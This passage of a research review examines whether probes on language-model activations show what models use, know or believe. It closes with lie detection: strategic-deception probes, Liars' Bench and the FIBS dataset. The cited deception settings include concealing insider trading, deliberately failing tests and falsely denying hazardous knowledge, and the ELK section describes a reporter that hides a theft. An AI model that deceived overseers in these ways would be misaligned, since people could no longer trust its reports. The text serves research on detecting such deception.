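But a component may use less than it could extract. The probe was trained to predict the label, while the layer's weights are fixed and were trained for something else, usually predicting the next token. The layer's thousands of hidden units may or may not include two that compare a with b.

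Copying the architecture also does little to prevent a probe from memorising labels, although Pimentel and colleagues expect the principle to limit a probe's capacity. If activations have 4,096 coordinates and the MLP has 16,384 hidden units, its first weight matrix alone holds about 67 million numbers. A probe of that size could memorise many labels.

One way to narrow the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is to keep the model's own weights, as Pimentel and colleagues did when they examined BERT's real attention heads. For an MLP, one could record the layer's hidden activations and train only a linear probe on them. If the probe can easily decode whether a and b agree, the layer may have computed it. But thousands of random hidden units would also make this linearly decodable, so the probe needs to do clearly better with the real weights than with shuffled ones.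 Even then, the next step in the model might not use the result, so an intervention is still needed, though the probe can help narrow down where to make it.

### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

DAS normally allows only rotations, which cannot find a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. The obvious remedy is to let φ be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ may be any invertible map, the test becomes empty. Given five assumptions, there is always a map under which any network matches any algorithm for its task perfectly. In plain words, the assumptions are:

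1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless, as it is for finite strings of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm a place, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

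None of these is far-fetched. Nikolaou and colleagues proved something very close to the second for language models, as described earlier.

A small invented example shows how a map can produce a false match. Suppose an activation holds a, b and a third value y, which is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ, so that y = ab. An earlier layer has made the comparison, and later layers read only y. Someone proposes instead that the later layers still compare a with b. The proposal is false, but consider the map

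φ(a, b, y) = (a, b, yab)

The last entry is 1 for every real input, because y = ab. Replacing the first entry with a′ from a source input gives (a′, b, 1), and undoing the map then gives an activation with y = a′b, so the network always outputs what the false proposal predicts. The map itself compared a′ with b. No linear map could do this, because whether replacing a should raise or lower y depends on b.

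The general proof works similarly. Since the activation identifies the input, φ can compute the algorithm's values for that input. After a swap, φ can return an activation that leads to the right answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps. In one task, the comparison of two pairs of objects mentioned earlier, their most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained MLP. In the other, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a text that introduced Juana and Kristi. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then chooses the name. With a nonlinear map, IIA was close to perfect even for Pythia models with random weights.

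These untrained models cannot do the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and the theorem does not cover them, but the problem occurs in them anyway. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability, which makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned some of the task.

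### Two replies to the theorem

One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues themselves call it a form of extreme overfitting. When they used different names for training and testing in the Pythia task, IIA on the new names was low. For another algorithm, which first copies one of the objects, their reversible networks also failed to learn a map and scored about 50%.

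Generalisation is therefore a useful test, but only if the new inputs differ enough from the probe's training data. The near-perfect scores on untrained models also came from held-out examples, but the names in those examples had appeared in the training data.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and offer a second reply. They compare the theorem to older "triviality arguments" by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. One response is to restrict the allowed maps, for instance to linear ones. Another is to add an independent account of what counts as a representation, so that a mapping alone is not enough.

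Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a strange map, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they say that not every such claim is explanatory. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in untested cases, and this is more likely when the map picks out variables the network itself uses. They cite work by Huang and others in which linearly located variables helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

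Causal abstraction avoids the theorem if it is tied to a restricted account of representation. But restricting φ to linear maps rules out the possibility that the model uses a nonlinear encoding, which is what is in dispute when only a nonlinear probe works. A better restriction would be based on evidence about the network, such as which functions its next layer computes.

### Spurious pathways through linear maps

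*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a linear map can create a false match by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output.

Their motivating example is a model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. The neuron's value, g, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Another value, n, determines whether the verb is singular or plural, with a positive n giving a plural. The numbers here are invented. If the subject is always singular, n might be −0.5 in every sentence.

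We now swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal between g and n. Going from "the man" to "the woman" changes g by 2 and leaves n unchanged. Projected onto the diagonal, that difference becomes a change of 1 in both g and n. So n rises to 0.5, and the model predicts "are" instead of "is". Gender appears to control the verb, although nothing in the model reads g.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always do this if both directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along the first, relative to their spread. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia 1B, a trained map made the subject's gender control the verb's number, a rule that English does not have.

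Their other main example is more worrying because the false match looks plausible. A model adding 27 and 64 might represent the carried 1, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed this variable. Rotations alone could not find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. Swapping values along one of these coordinates changed the tens digit as the carry algorithm predicted.

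Two checks counted against the finding. First, the researchers moved activations throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs. Second, removing both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The researchers caution that models can compensate for a missing component, so this second result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not need the two dimensions.

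### Does training a probe only on labels avoid the problem?

In the gender example, a probe trained to predict gender would put all its weight on g, because n is the same in every sentence. Editing the activation through this probe would change only g and leave the verb unchanged, which would correctly suggest that the model doesn't use the gender information. A DAS map finds the diagonal only because it is trained to change the verb.

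Training on labels removes the most direct cause of a false match, but others remain. If women were more often the subjects of plural verbs in the probe's training data, the probe would give some weight to n, and editing through the probe would change the verb. *Parasite Features* raises the related possibility that a linear probe happens to find a direction that also steers an unrelated output. Researchers often try several layers and edit strengths and report the one that changes the output most, which makes the selection depend on the behaviour again. They can avoid this by choosing the layer and strength on separate data.

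With a nonlinear probe, a successful edit may show that the model uses the ingredients of the labelled property without showing that it uses the property itself. Training on labels does not solve this problem. If a probe decodes whether a and b agree, the easiest way to change its output is to change a or b. If the edit changes a, a model that uses a for something else will respond even if it never compares a with b. This is probably why editing through the black-and-white probe worked in Othello-GPT.

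Editing through a probe trained on labels is therefore better evidence than editing through a map trained on behaviour, especially when φ is nonlinear. But the outcome has to depend on the property itself, and showing this requires more than one edit.

### What evidence would support "used"?

Suppose again that only a nonlinear probe can decode whether a and b agree, while linear probes can decode each value separately. We can take an input where both values are +1 and use the linear probes to change the encoded value of a, b, or both to −1. The expected results depend on how the model uses a and b.

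| Swapped | Values afterwards | If the output depends on agreement | If it depends on a alone | If it needs both to be +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1, +1 | changes | changes | changes |
| b | +1, −1 | changes | stays the same | changes |
| Both | −1, −1 | stays the same | changes | changes |

The last row matters most. Swapping both values is the largest edit, and only a model that uses their agreement should give its original output afterwards. General damage to the activation would not produce this pattern. The same swaps should not affect unrelated abilities, and the pattern should hold for new subject matter as well as new examples.

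The procedure also needs to give negative results in control cases. Edits of the same size in random directions should have little effect, and so should the original edits in an untrained network. Researchers can also give the method a false algorithm or arbitrary labels and check that it finds no match. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and others have adapted Hewitt and Liang's controls to causal methods in this way.

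If the model stores the property in a truly nonlinear code, there may be no separate values to swap. Researchers can then swap whole activations between pairs of inputs that differ in the property and as little else as possible. This method requires no learned map, but it depends on how closely the inputs match in other respects.

Results like these would show that the model's later computation depends on whether a and b agree, but not where the model compares them. The next layer's hidden units are a natural place to look. If some of them respond to agreement, researchers can keep a and b fixed and set those units to the values they would have for the opposite answer. If the output then changes as it did when only a or only b was swapped, the model is using a comparison that those units make.

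## When does decodable information amount to knowledge or belief?

If the swaps work as predicted and a later layer does compare a with b, then the model uses their agreement. But as the earlier punctuation example showed, that doesn't mean it believes that the values agree. Philosophers have proposed further conditions for belief, and they generally start from the point that carrying information isn't enough. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and they do so without a mind.

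Information alone also can't account for error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that displace what they see. At first the person reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the scene as it would without the prisms, because it depends on the scene just as reliably. To say that the person sees the object in the wrong place, we have to consider how that state guides the hand.

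### Harding's tests for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept conditions like these, and Harding adds a practical test for each.

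A property meets the information condition if a probe of any kind predicts it well on held-out examples, so a property that only an MLP can decode meets it.

We can test whether a model uses a property by editing the activation. The edit must make the property harder to decode for every probe that plausibly resembles how the later layers read it, while leaving other properties about as decodable as before. The model uses the property if the edit also worsens its output in a way that fits the property. For example, making it harder to decode whether a subject is singular or plural should bring the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" closer together. If the model switches from "is" to "was", the edit has disturbed something else.

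The test depends heavily on which probes count as plausible. Harding suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats both limits as open to revision. If only linear probes count, no probe can successfully decode whether a and b agree. The requirement then has no probes to apply to, so every edit satisfies it, even one that changes nothing. The test therefore makes sense for such a property only if small nonlinear probes count too.

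The other difficulty is that the edit must leave everything else unchanged. As with erasure, no edit can obscure whether a and b agree while keeping both values readable. An activation that holds only a and b therefore can't fully pass Harding's test for representing their agreement, even if a later layer compares them. This suggests that the activation represents the two values and only the later layer represents their agreement. By contrast, the onion code in small recurrent networks could pass, because an edit can change the second symbol of a sequence without changing the first. Harding expects experiments to meet these conditions only approximately, and allows that it may sometimes be indeterminate which of two properties an activation represents.

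Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we edit the activation until the plausible probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should now classify the sentence as grammatical. This kind of test is especially useful with an MLP probe, because a wrong reading might come from the probe rather than the model. If correcting the reading doesn't improve the output, we have no reason to attribute the error to the model.

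*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success or failure. It keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use, so a probe's success would still not be enough to establish representation.

### What neuroscientists learned from decoding brains

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with classifiers trained on brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if we can decode information from patterns of neural activity, we have strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Researchers already rejected this inference for nonlinear decoders, which can extract almost any feature, including features the brain could not use. They trusted linear decoders more, because a single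 neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders are also too good at finding information. In one brain-imaging study, a decoder was 86% accurate on activity from the primary visual cortex but only 65% accurate on activity from V5/MT+, the region specialised for visual motion. The regions' functions would suggest the opposite ranking. Decoders can miss information too. In another study, they failed to identify faces from a part of the macaque brain where single-neuron recordings showed that face identity was strongly represented.

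*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers used decimal features to decode numbers stored in binary. Decoding can work whenever one scheme maps systematically onto the other. Similarly, the MLP probe for Othello-GPT could decode pieces as black or white even though the network stored them as "mine" or "yours".

Linking decoded information to behaviour helps show whether the brain uses it. In a study of shape recognition, the shape's category was decodable from one visual region when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. It was decodable from earlier visual areas whether or not the answer was right. But Ritchie and colleagues do not think a correlation with behaviour is enough, because a region's information may need further processing before the brain can use it. They prefer to test a specific account of how the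 brain uses the activity. If people categorise objects by comparing patterns of activity with a boundary, objects whose patterns are close to the boundary should take longer to categorise, and two studies found that they did.

A similar test for an MLP truth probe would check whether the language model gives inconsistent answers about the statements nearest the probe's boundary, for instance when the question is reworded. A positive result would be better evidence than the probe's accuracy, though an edit that changes the model's answer would be better still.

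### Standards for belief

Belief requires more than representing a property of a sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for the model to tag a statement as true or false and use the tag in deciding what to output. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

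| Requirement | What it asks | How a truth signal that only an MLP can decode might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about statements the model should have true beliefs about | Easy to meet, but the MLP may have learned the facts from its labels |
| Coherence | The signal is consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations such as "A and B" | Can be met, but the MLP may have learned how negation works |
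| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | Can be met if the MLP succeeds on subjects missing from its training |
| Use | The model relies on the signal in the way an agent relies on a belief | The probe's success says nothing either way |

Accuracy is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth, because on any list of settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes trained on statements without negation. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence doesn't settle the matter either, because the property of being believed by most Westerners behaves consistently enough under rewording and negation to be mistaken for truth.

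For nonlinear probes, uniformity is the most interesting requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model lacks a uniform code if it marks truth along one dimension but reverses the direction from subject to subject. Let p be the position along that dimension, and let s be +1 for statements about cities and −1 for statements about plants. Then

truth = p × s

This is the agreement problem again. A linear probe trained on both subjects fails, while an MLP can learn to reverse its reading of p for plants. But if the MLP has only memorised which subjects need reversing, it will have no rule for animals. If it gets animals right too, the activation must contain information about how to read p. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this by making uniformity relative to the available decoding methods, and they expect better methods to reveal uniformity that simple probes miss.

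To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the signal works like a belief. The agreement of a and b in the punctuation example fails this test, because it affects only the punctuation. Testing for use more broadly is hard, because truthful and deceptive models both benefit from accurate beliefs but behave quite differently.

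The four requirements for belief do not include linear accessibility. A nonlinear code could meet them all, but the evidence would have to come mainly from new subjects and interventions.

### The reporter problem

Accuracy also depends on having labels that people can trust. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines what happens when people can't check the hardest cases. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond, part of which, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera went on showing it, and the predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to report whether the diamond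 is still there.

People can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels with the same loss. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better.

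Extra capacity makes this worse. Suppose two cameras film a vault whose lights are sometimes on and sometimes off. Let a be +1 if the first camera shows the lights on and −1 if it shows them off, and define b the same way for the second camera. A person concludes that the diamond is safe if the cameras match, because a thief would have replaced one of the feeds. Let d be +1 if the predictor itself concludes that the diamond is safe, and −1 if it doesn't.

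| Case | a | b | d | Reading d | Comparing a with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +1 | +1 | +1 | safe | safe |
| Training | −1 | −1 | +1 | safe | safe |
| Training | +1 | −1 | −1 | stolen | stolen |
| Training | −1 | +1 | −1 | stolen | stolen |
| Both feeds replaced | +1 | +1 | −1 | stolen | safe |

A linear probe trained on equal numbers of the four training cases puts all its weight on d, because neither camera alone predicts the label. An MLP could also learn to use d, but it could just as well compare the cameras instead, or combine the two methods. In general, expanding a family of probes keeps every probe that already fit the labels and can add others that fit them too.

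Penalising complexity may favour a reporter that copies the predictor's conclusion, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and copying may take much less computation than imitating a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that this direct translation would be the most natural way to answer. A penalty also discourages a reporter from fitting occasional mistakes in the labels.

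The case against is that the simplest reader may be the human simulator. Suppose instead that the person trusts one camera, and the predictor stores its own conclusion as whether two other values agree. A linear probe would then learn to read the camera, and only a nonlinear probe could decode the predictor's conclusion. Christiano and colleagues describe a less artificial version, in which the predictor records what is at every position in space but has no single variable for the diamond's location, so a translator would have to search all the positions. The further the predictor's concepts are from ours, the longer the translation is likely to be, while imitating a person stays about as hard.

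Other remedies have similar gaps. One is to have someone plan a theft to fool other people and then supply the true label. A reporter that reasons as well as possible in human terms would still fit these labels, and would fail only when the tampering relied on physics that no human understands. Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could satisfy this by using the state as a random seed to choose among scenarios that fit the video.

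*Two challenges for ELK* raises the further problem of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. A good predictor may well represent what a person would conclude, so even a simple linear probe could decode that conclusion instead of the model's own belief.

### Knowledge that models do not express

If a model can hold information that is missing from its answers, probes should sometimes be more accurate than those answers. Researchers have found many such cases, but what they mean depends on how the answers were scored.

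*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes did better every time, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. But the probes had been trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the models answered without any. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probes on two of the three sets. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common on only one set.

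Combining the two methods often improved accuracy further, which Liu and colleagues took to mean that the model must encode some information nonlinearly. But the improvement doesn't require nonlinear encoding, because two linear readings of different activations can complement each other. The probe used an activation computed after the answer, while the model's own probability for the answer came from an activation before it.

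Gekhman and colleagues found an average gap of 40% between internal and external scoring. This gap is harder to dismiss because their external methods already used the model's output probabilities.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for where such information gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES to all of them, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on argument patterns it had not trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

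The output margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margin can separate valid from invalid conclusions even when the answers don't, because the model answers YES whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margins are 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. The ranking is perfect, but every answer is YES. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 makes every answer correct. In the real model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and refitting the threshold raised accuracy to 81.0%.

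| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a refitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one mainly because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO.

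Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since its AUROC was still 0.817 without the premises. The premises mattered most when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles swapped. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Three diagnoses, and a possible fourth

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance.

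| Diagnosis | Output margin | Linear probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | good | good | Refitting one number |
| Concealment | near chance | good | Access to the activations |
| Absence | near chance | near chance | Nothing that a linear probe could recover |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model's main problem was a wrong threshold. The concealed part is the remaining difference of about 0.08 between its probe and its margin, which shrinks to 0.01 or less in the larger models. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. Their results show this for these logic problems, but not for factual questions like those of Gekhman and colleagues, where a large gap remained after accounting for output probabilities.

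In a second task, they found that the information was close to absent. The model read a list of moves on a grid and had to say whether a stated final position was correct. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. For two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704.

All of these probes were linear, so a verdict that only an MLP could decode would count as absent. On the grid task, the model might lack the verdict but still have the information needed to reach it. Suppose the model had worked out the true final position and stored it alongside the stated one. Whether the two match is another agreement problem, so an MLP could decode the verdict even if the model had never compared them. Training a linear probe to predict the true final position would test whether the model had stored it.

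A nonlinear-only signal would therefore suggest a fourth diagnosis, in which the model has either the ingredients of the answer or the answer itself in a nonlinear code. The margin helps show whether the model goes on to use this information. Because the margin is a weighted sum of the final activation (after a rescaling), it can't track a verdict that no weighted sum can decode from that activation. If an MLP decodes the verdict from a middle layer and the margin later tracks it too, the model has probably completed the comparison and carried the result to its output. If the margin stays at chance, the model's answer gives no reason to credit it with the verdict.

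An MLP probe would also need stronger baselines than a linear probe would. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, then used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, to predict whether each conclusion was correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the model's activations. A nonlinear probe could reconstruct such features from the activations, and its accuracy could then be mistaken for evidence of knowledge.

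### Knowledge as a disposition to act

On a dispositional account, knowing or believing something depends on how one is inclined to act rather than on what one holds internally. To believe that a conclusion follows is to be ready to assert it, rely on it in further reasoning and object when someone denies it. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation of truth. Decision theorists, for example, infer beliefs from choices. Someone who chooses a dollar if P is true over a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. People also attributed beliefs to one another successfully long before they could look inside a brain.

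By this standard, the model that always answers YES shows no knowledge under the plain prompt. After four worked examples, it got 81.4% right. The examples moved its average margin almost exactly to the threshold while largely preserving how the problems ranked by margin, which suggests that they brought out an existing ability. The better answers are direct evidence of that ability, while the probe only gave a reason to look for it.

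A dispositional account needs a limit on how far the conditions may change before we are looking at a different model. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems and trained them with rewards for correct answers. In their best runs, the first reached 8.5% and the second reached 55%. The second checkpoint was clearly closer to being able to do arithmetic, but someone who would learn French quickly doesn't yet know French. Deciding how much training to allow is a similar problem to deciding how complex a probe may be.

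On this view, a model doesn't know a property if no prompt or situation makes it act on that property, however well an MLP decodes it. Probes are at most indirect evidence of knowledge, and are useful when they predict what the model would do.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because behaviour is hard to interpret. It's unclear whether language models have preferences, and paying one for an accurate forecast gives it no reason to be honest. They also wrote in 2024 that language models do not plan over the long term, which is no longer true of models that carry out long tasks as agents. These models give us much more behaviour to observe, but a model that behaves well in every test could still act differently in an untested situation.

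A dispositional account also covers untested situations, so it leaves a role for probes. A nonlinear probe would be good evidence of a disposition if it correctly predicted, before testing, which new situations would make the model act on the property.

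## Do nonlinear probes catch lies that linear probes miss?

On the evidence up to late 2026, nonlinear probes catch few lies that well-trained linear probes miss. Lie detection is a hard test of whether a probe can predict behaviour in new situations, because the probe has to work on lies unlike its training examples. Better training data has usually helped more than a more flexible probe, and on at least one model, reading more of the activations seems to have helped too.

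### From false statements to lies

In an influential early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained an MLP on a language model's activations to separate true statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", from false ones. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements, accuracy fell to around chance, as described earlier. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the probes misclassified even negations of statements from their own training set.

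This failure looks like another agreement problem. Let m be +1 if the things named in a statement belong together, as Paris and France do in a sentence about capitals, and −1 if they don't. Let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

truth = m × p

An MLP can compute this product. But the training statements contained no negations, so p was always +1 and m alone fitted every label. The MLP had no reason to learn the product, and its extra flexibility was wasted. (A probe that used only m would get every negated statement wrong. The real probes scored near chance, so they must have relied on something less tidy.)

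Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues studied the intention to deceive rather than false statements in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They gave a model the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They cut off the end of each statement so that the probe could not just detect whether it was true. The probe separated deceptive from honest responses in quite different scenarios, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a test, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

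Later work found that this probe often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake does not affect the AUROCs.

### What happens on new kinds of lie?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained several kinds of probe on general examples of honest and deceptive chat, including 1,000 from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. The table gives AUROCs for probes about a fifth and two thirds of the way through the layers of the model Mistral Small 3.1.

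| Lies in the test set | Linear (logistic), transferred | Quadratic, transferred | Linear, trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.82 |
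| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The first two probes used the same training data and activations, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding products of coordinates. The quadratic probe did slightly worse. The third probe is linear, like the first, but Moustafa and colleagues trained it on one half of each test set and scored it on the other. It reached 0.93, so the lies can be decoded linearly, and the transferred probes must have failed for another reason.

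The third probe also read different activations. Moustafa and colleagues asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and took the activation at the last token. Another of their linear probes read the same token but was trained on the general data, and it averaged only 0.41. The choice of token was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement seems to have come from training on the right kind of lie.

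The 0.93 is an optimistic figure because the probe was trained and tested on halves of one dataset. Such a probe can use anything that distinguishes that dataset's lies from its honest answers, such as the wording of a prompt. The result shows that a linear probe can separate these transcripts, but not that it has found a general signal for lying.

On denials of hazardous knowledge, the probe's AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing, and reversing its scores would raise it to 0.87. The probe had found a direction related to lying, but on this test set it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn when to reverse the direction, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's example of cities and plants, but it would need training examples from both kinds of situation, which the general examples evidently did not include.

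On a second model, Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe did better, averaging 0.54 against 0.49. Most of that gain came from the same test set, where it raised the AUROC on ordinary activations from 0.35, which is worse than guessing, to 0.54, which is only slightly better.

Quadratic and higher-order probes have done better on another safety task. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, introduced truncated polynomial classifiers, which start from a linear probe and add terms of increasing degree:

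score(x) = c + w · x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree, and each uₖᵣ is a learned direction with its own weight λₖᵣ. Training adds one degree at a time and freezes the earlier terms, so a user can stop after the linear part when a case is clear and compute more terms otherwise. Oldfield and colleagues trained these classifiers to recognise harmful prompts. On some prompt categories, the classifiers were up to 10% more accurate than linear probes. Over all categories, the gain in F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.04 and 1.35 points across four models. Recognising a harmful request doesn't require knowing what the model believes, so even a large gain would not show that detecting lies requires a nonlinear probe.

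### Deception has several forms

Probes may transfer badly partly because there is no single signal for deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten datasets. They used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method but varied the instructions. Some pairs of instructions described a type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling part of the truth.

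| Linear probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure partly reflects selection, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that matching a probe to a type of deception helps when the type is known in advance. The choice of instructions explained about 71% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the choice of layer explained less than 3%.

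A linear probe trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes used the response itself, without a follow-up question. A nonlinear probe could hardly improve on these scores, at least when the test lies resemble the training lies.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for several directions within one kind of deception. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then erased linear directions one at a time, much as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, until probes could no longer distinguish the two kinds of argument. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for two larger models, so no single direction held all the information. That doesn't imply 100 kinds of lie, since a model may spread one signal redundantly over many directions.

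EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, reported stronger evidence that lies take different forms. It tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but gave lies significantly lower deception scores than honest answers on at least one new dataset.

Even a far more flexible detector has trouble with new kinds of lie. Anthropic researchers collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

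A nonlinear probe would still have one advantage if deception takes several forms. Suppose bluffing shows up along one direction and concealment along another. An MLP can use one hidden unit for each and flag deception when either is strongly active. A single linear probe has to add the two signals, so a low value on one can cancel a high value on the other. The MLP might then catch more lies, even though the model encodes each form linearly. Two separate linear probes would work about as well if deception is flagged when either fires.

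### FIBS: training on lies that the transcript reveals

A larger and more varied training set might fix these problems. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, published in October, built the largest such set so far, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). They do not try to detect deception in the usual sense, which involves an intention to deceive, but look for statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if it meets any one of three criteria:

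1. **Contextual evidence.** The transcript contains clear evidence for it. For example, a tool has just reported that three tests failed.
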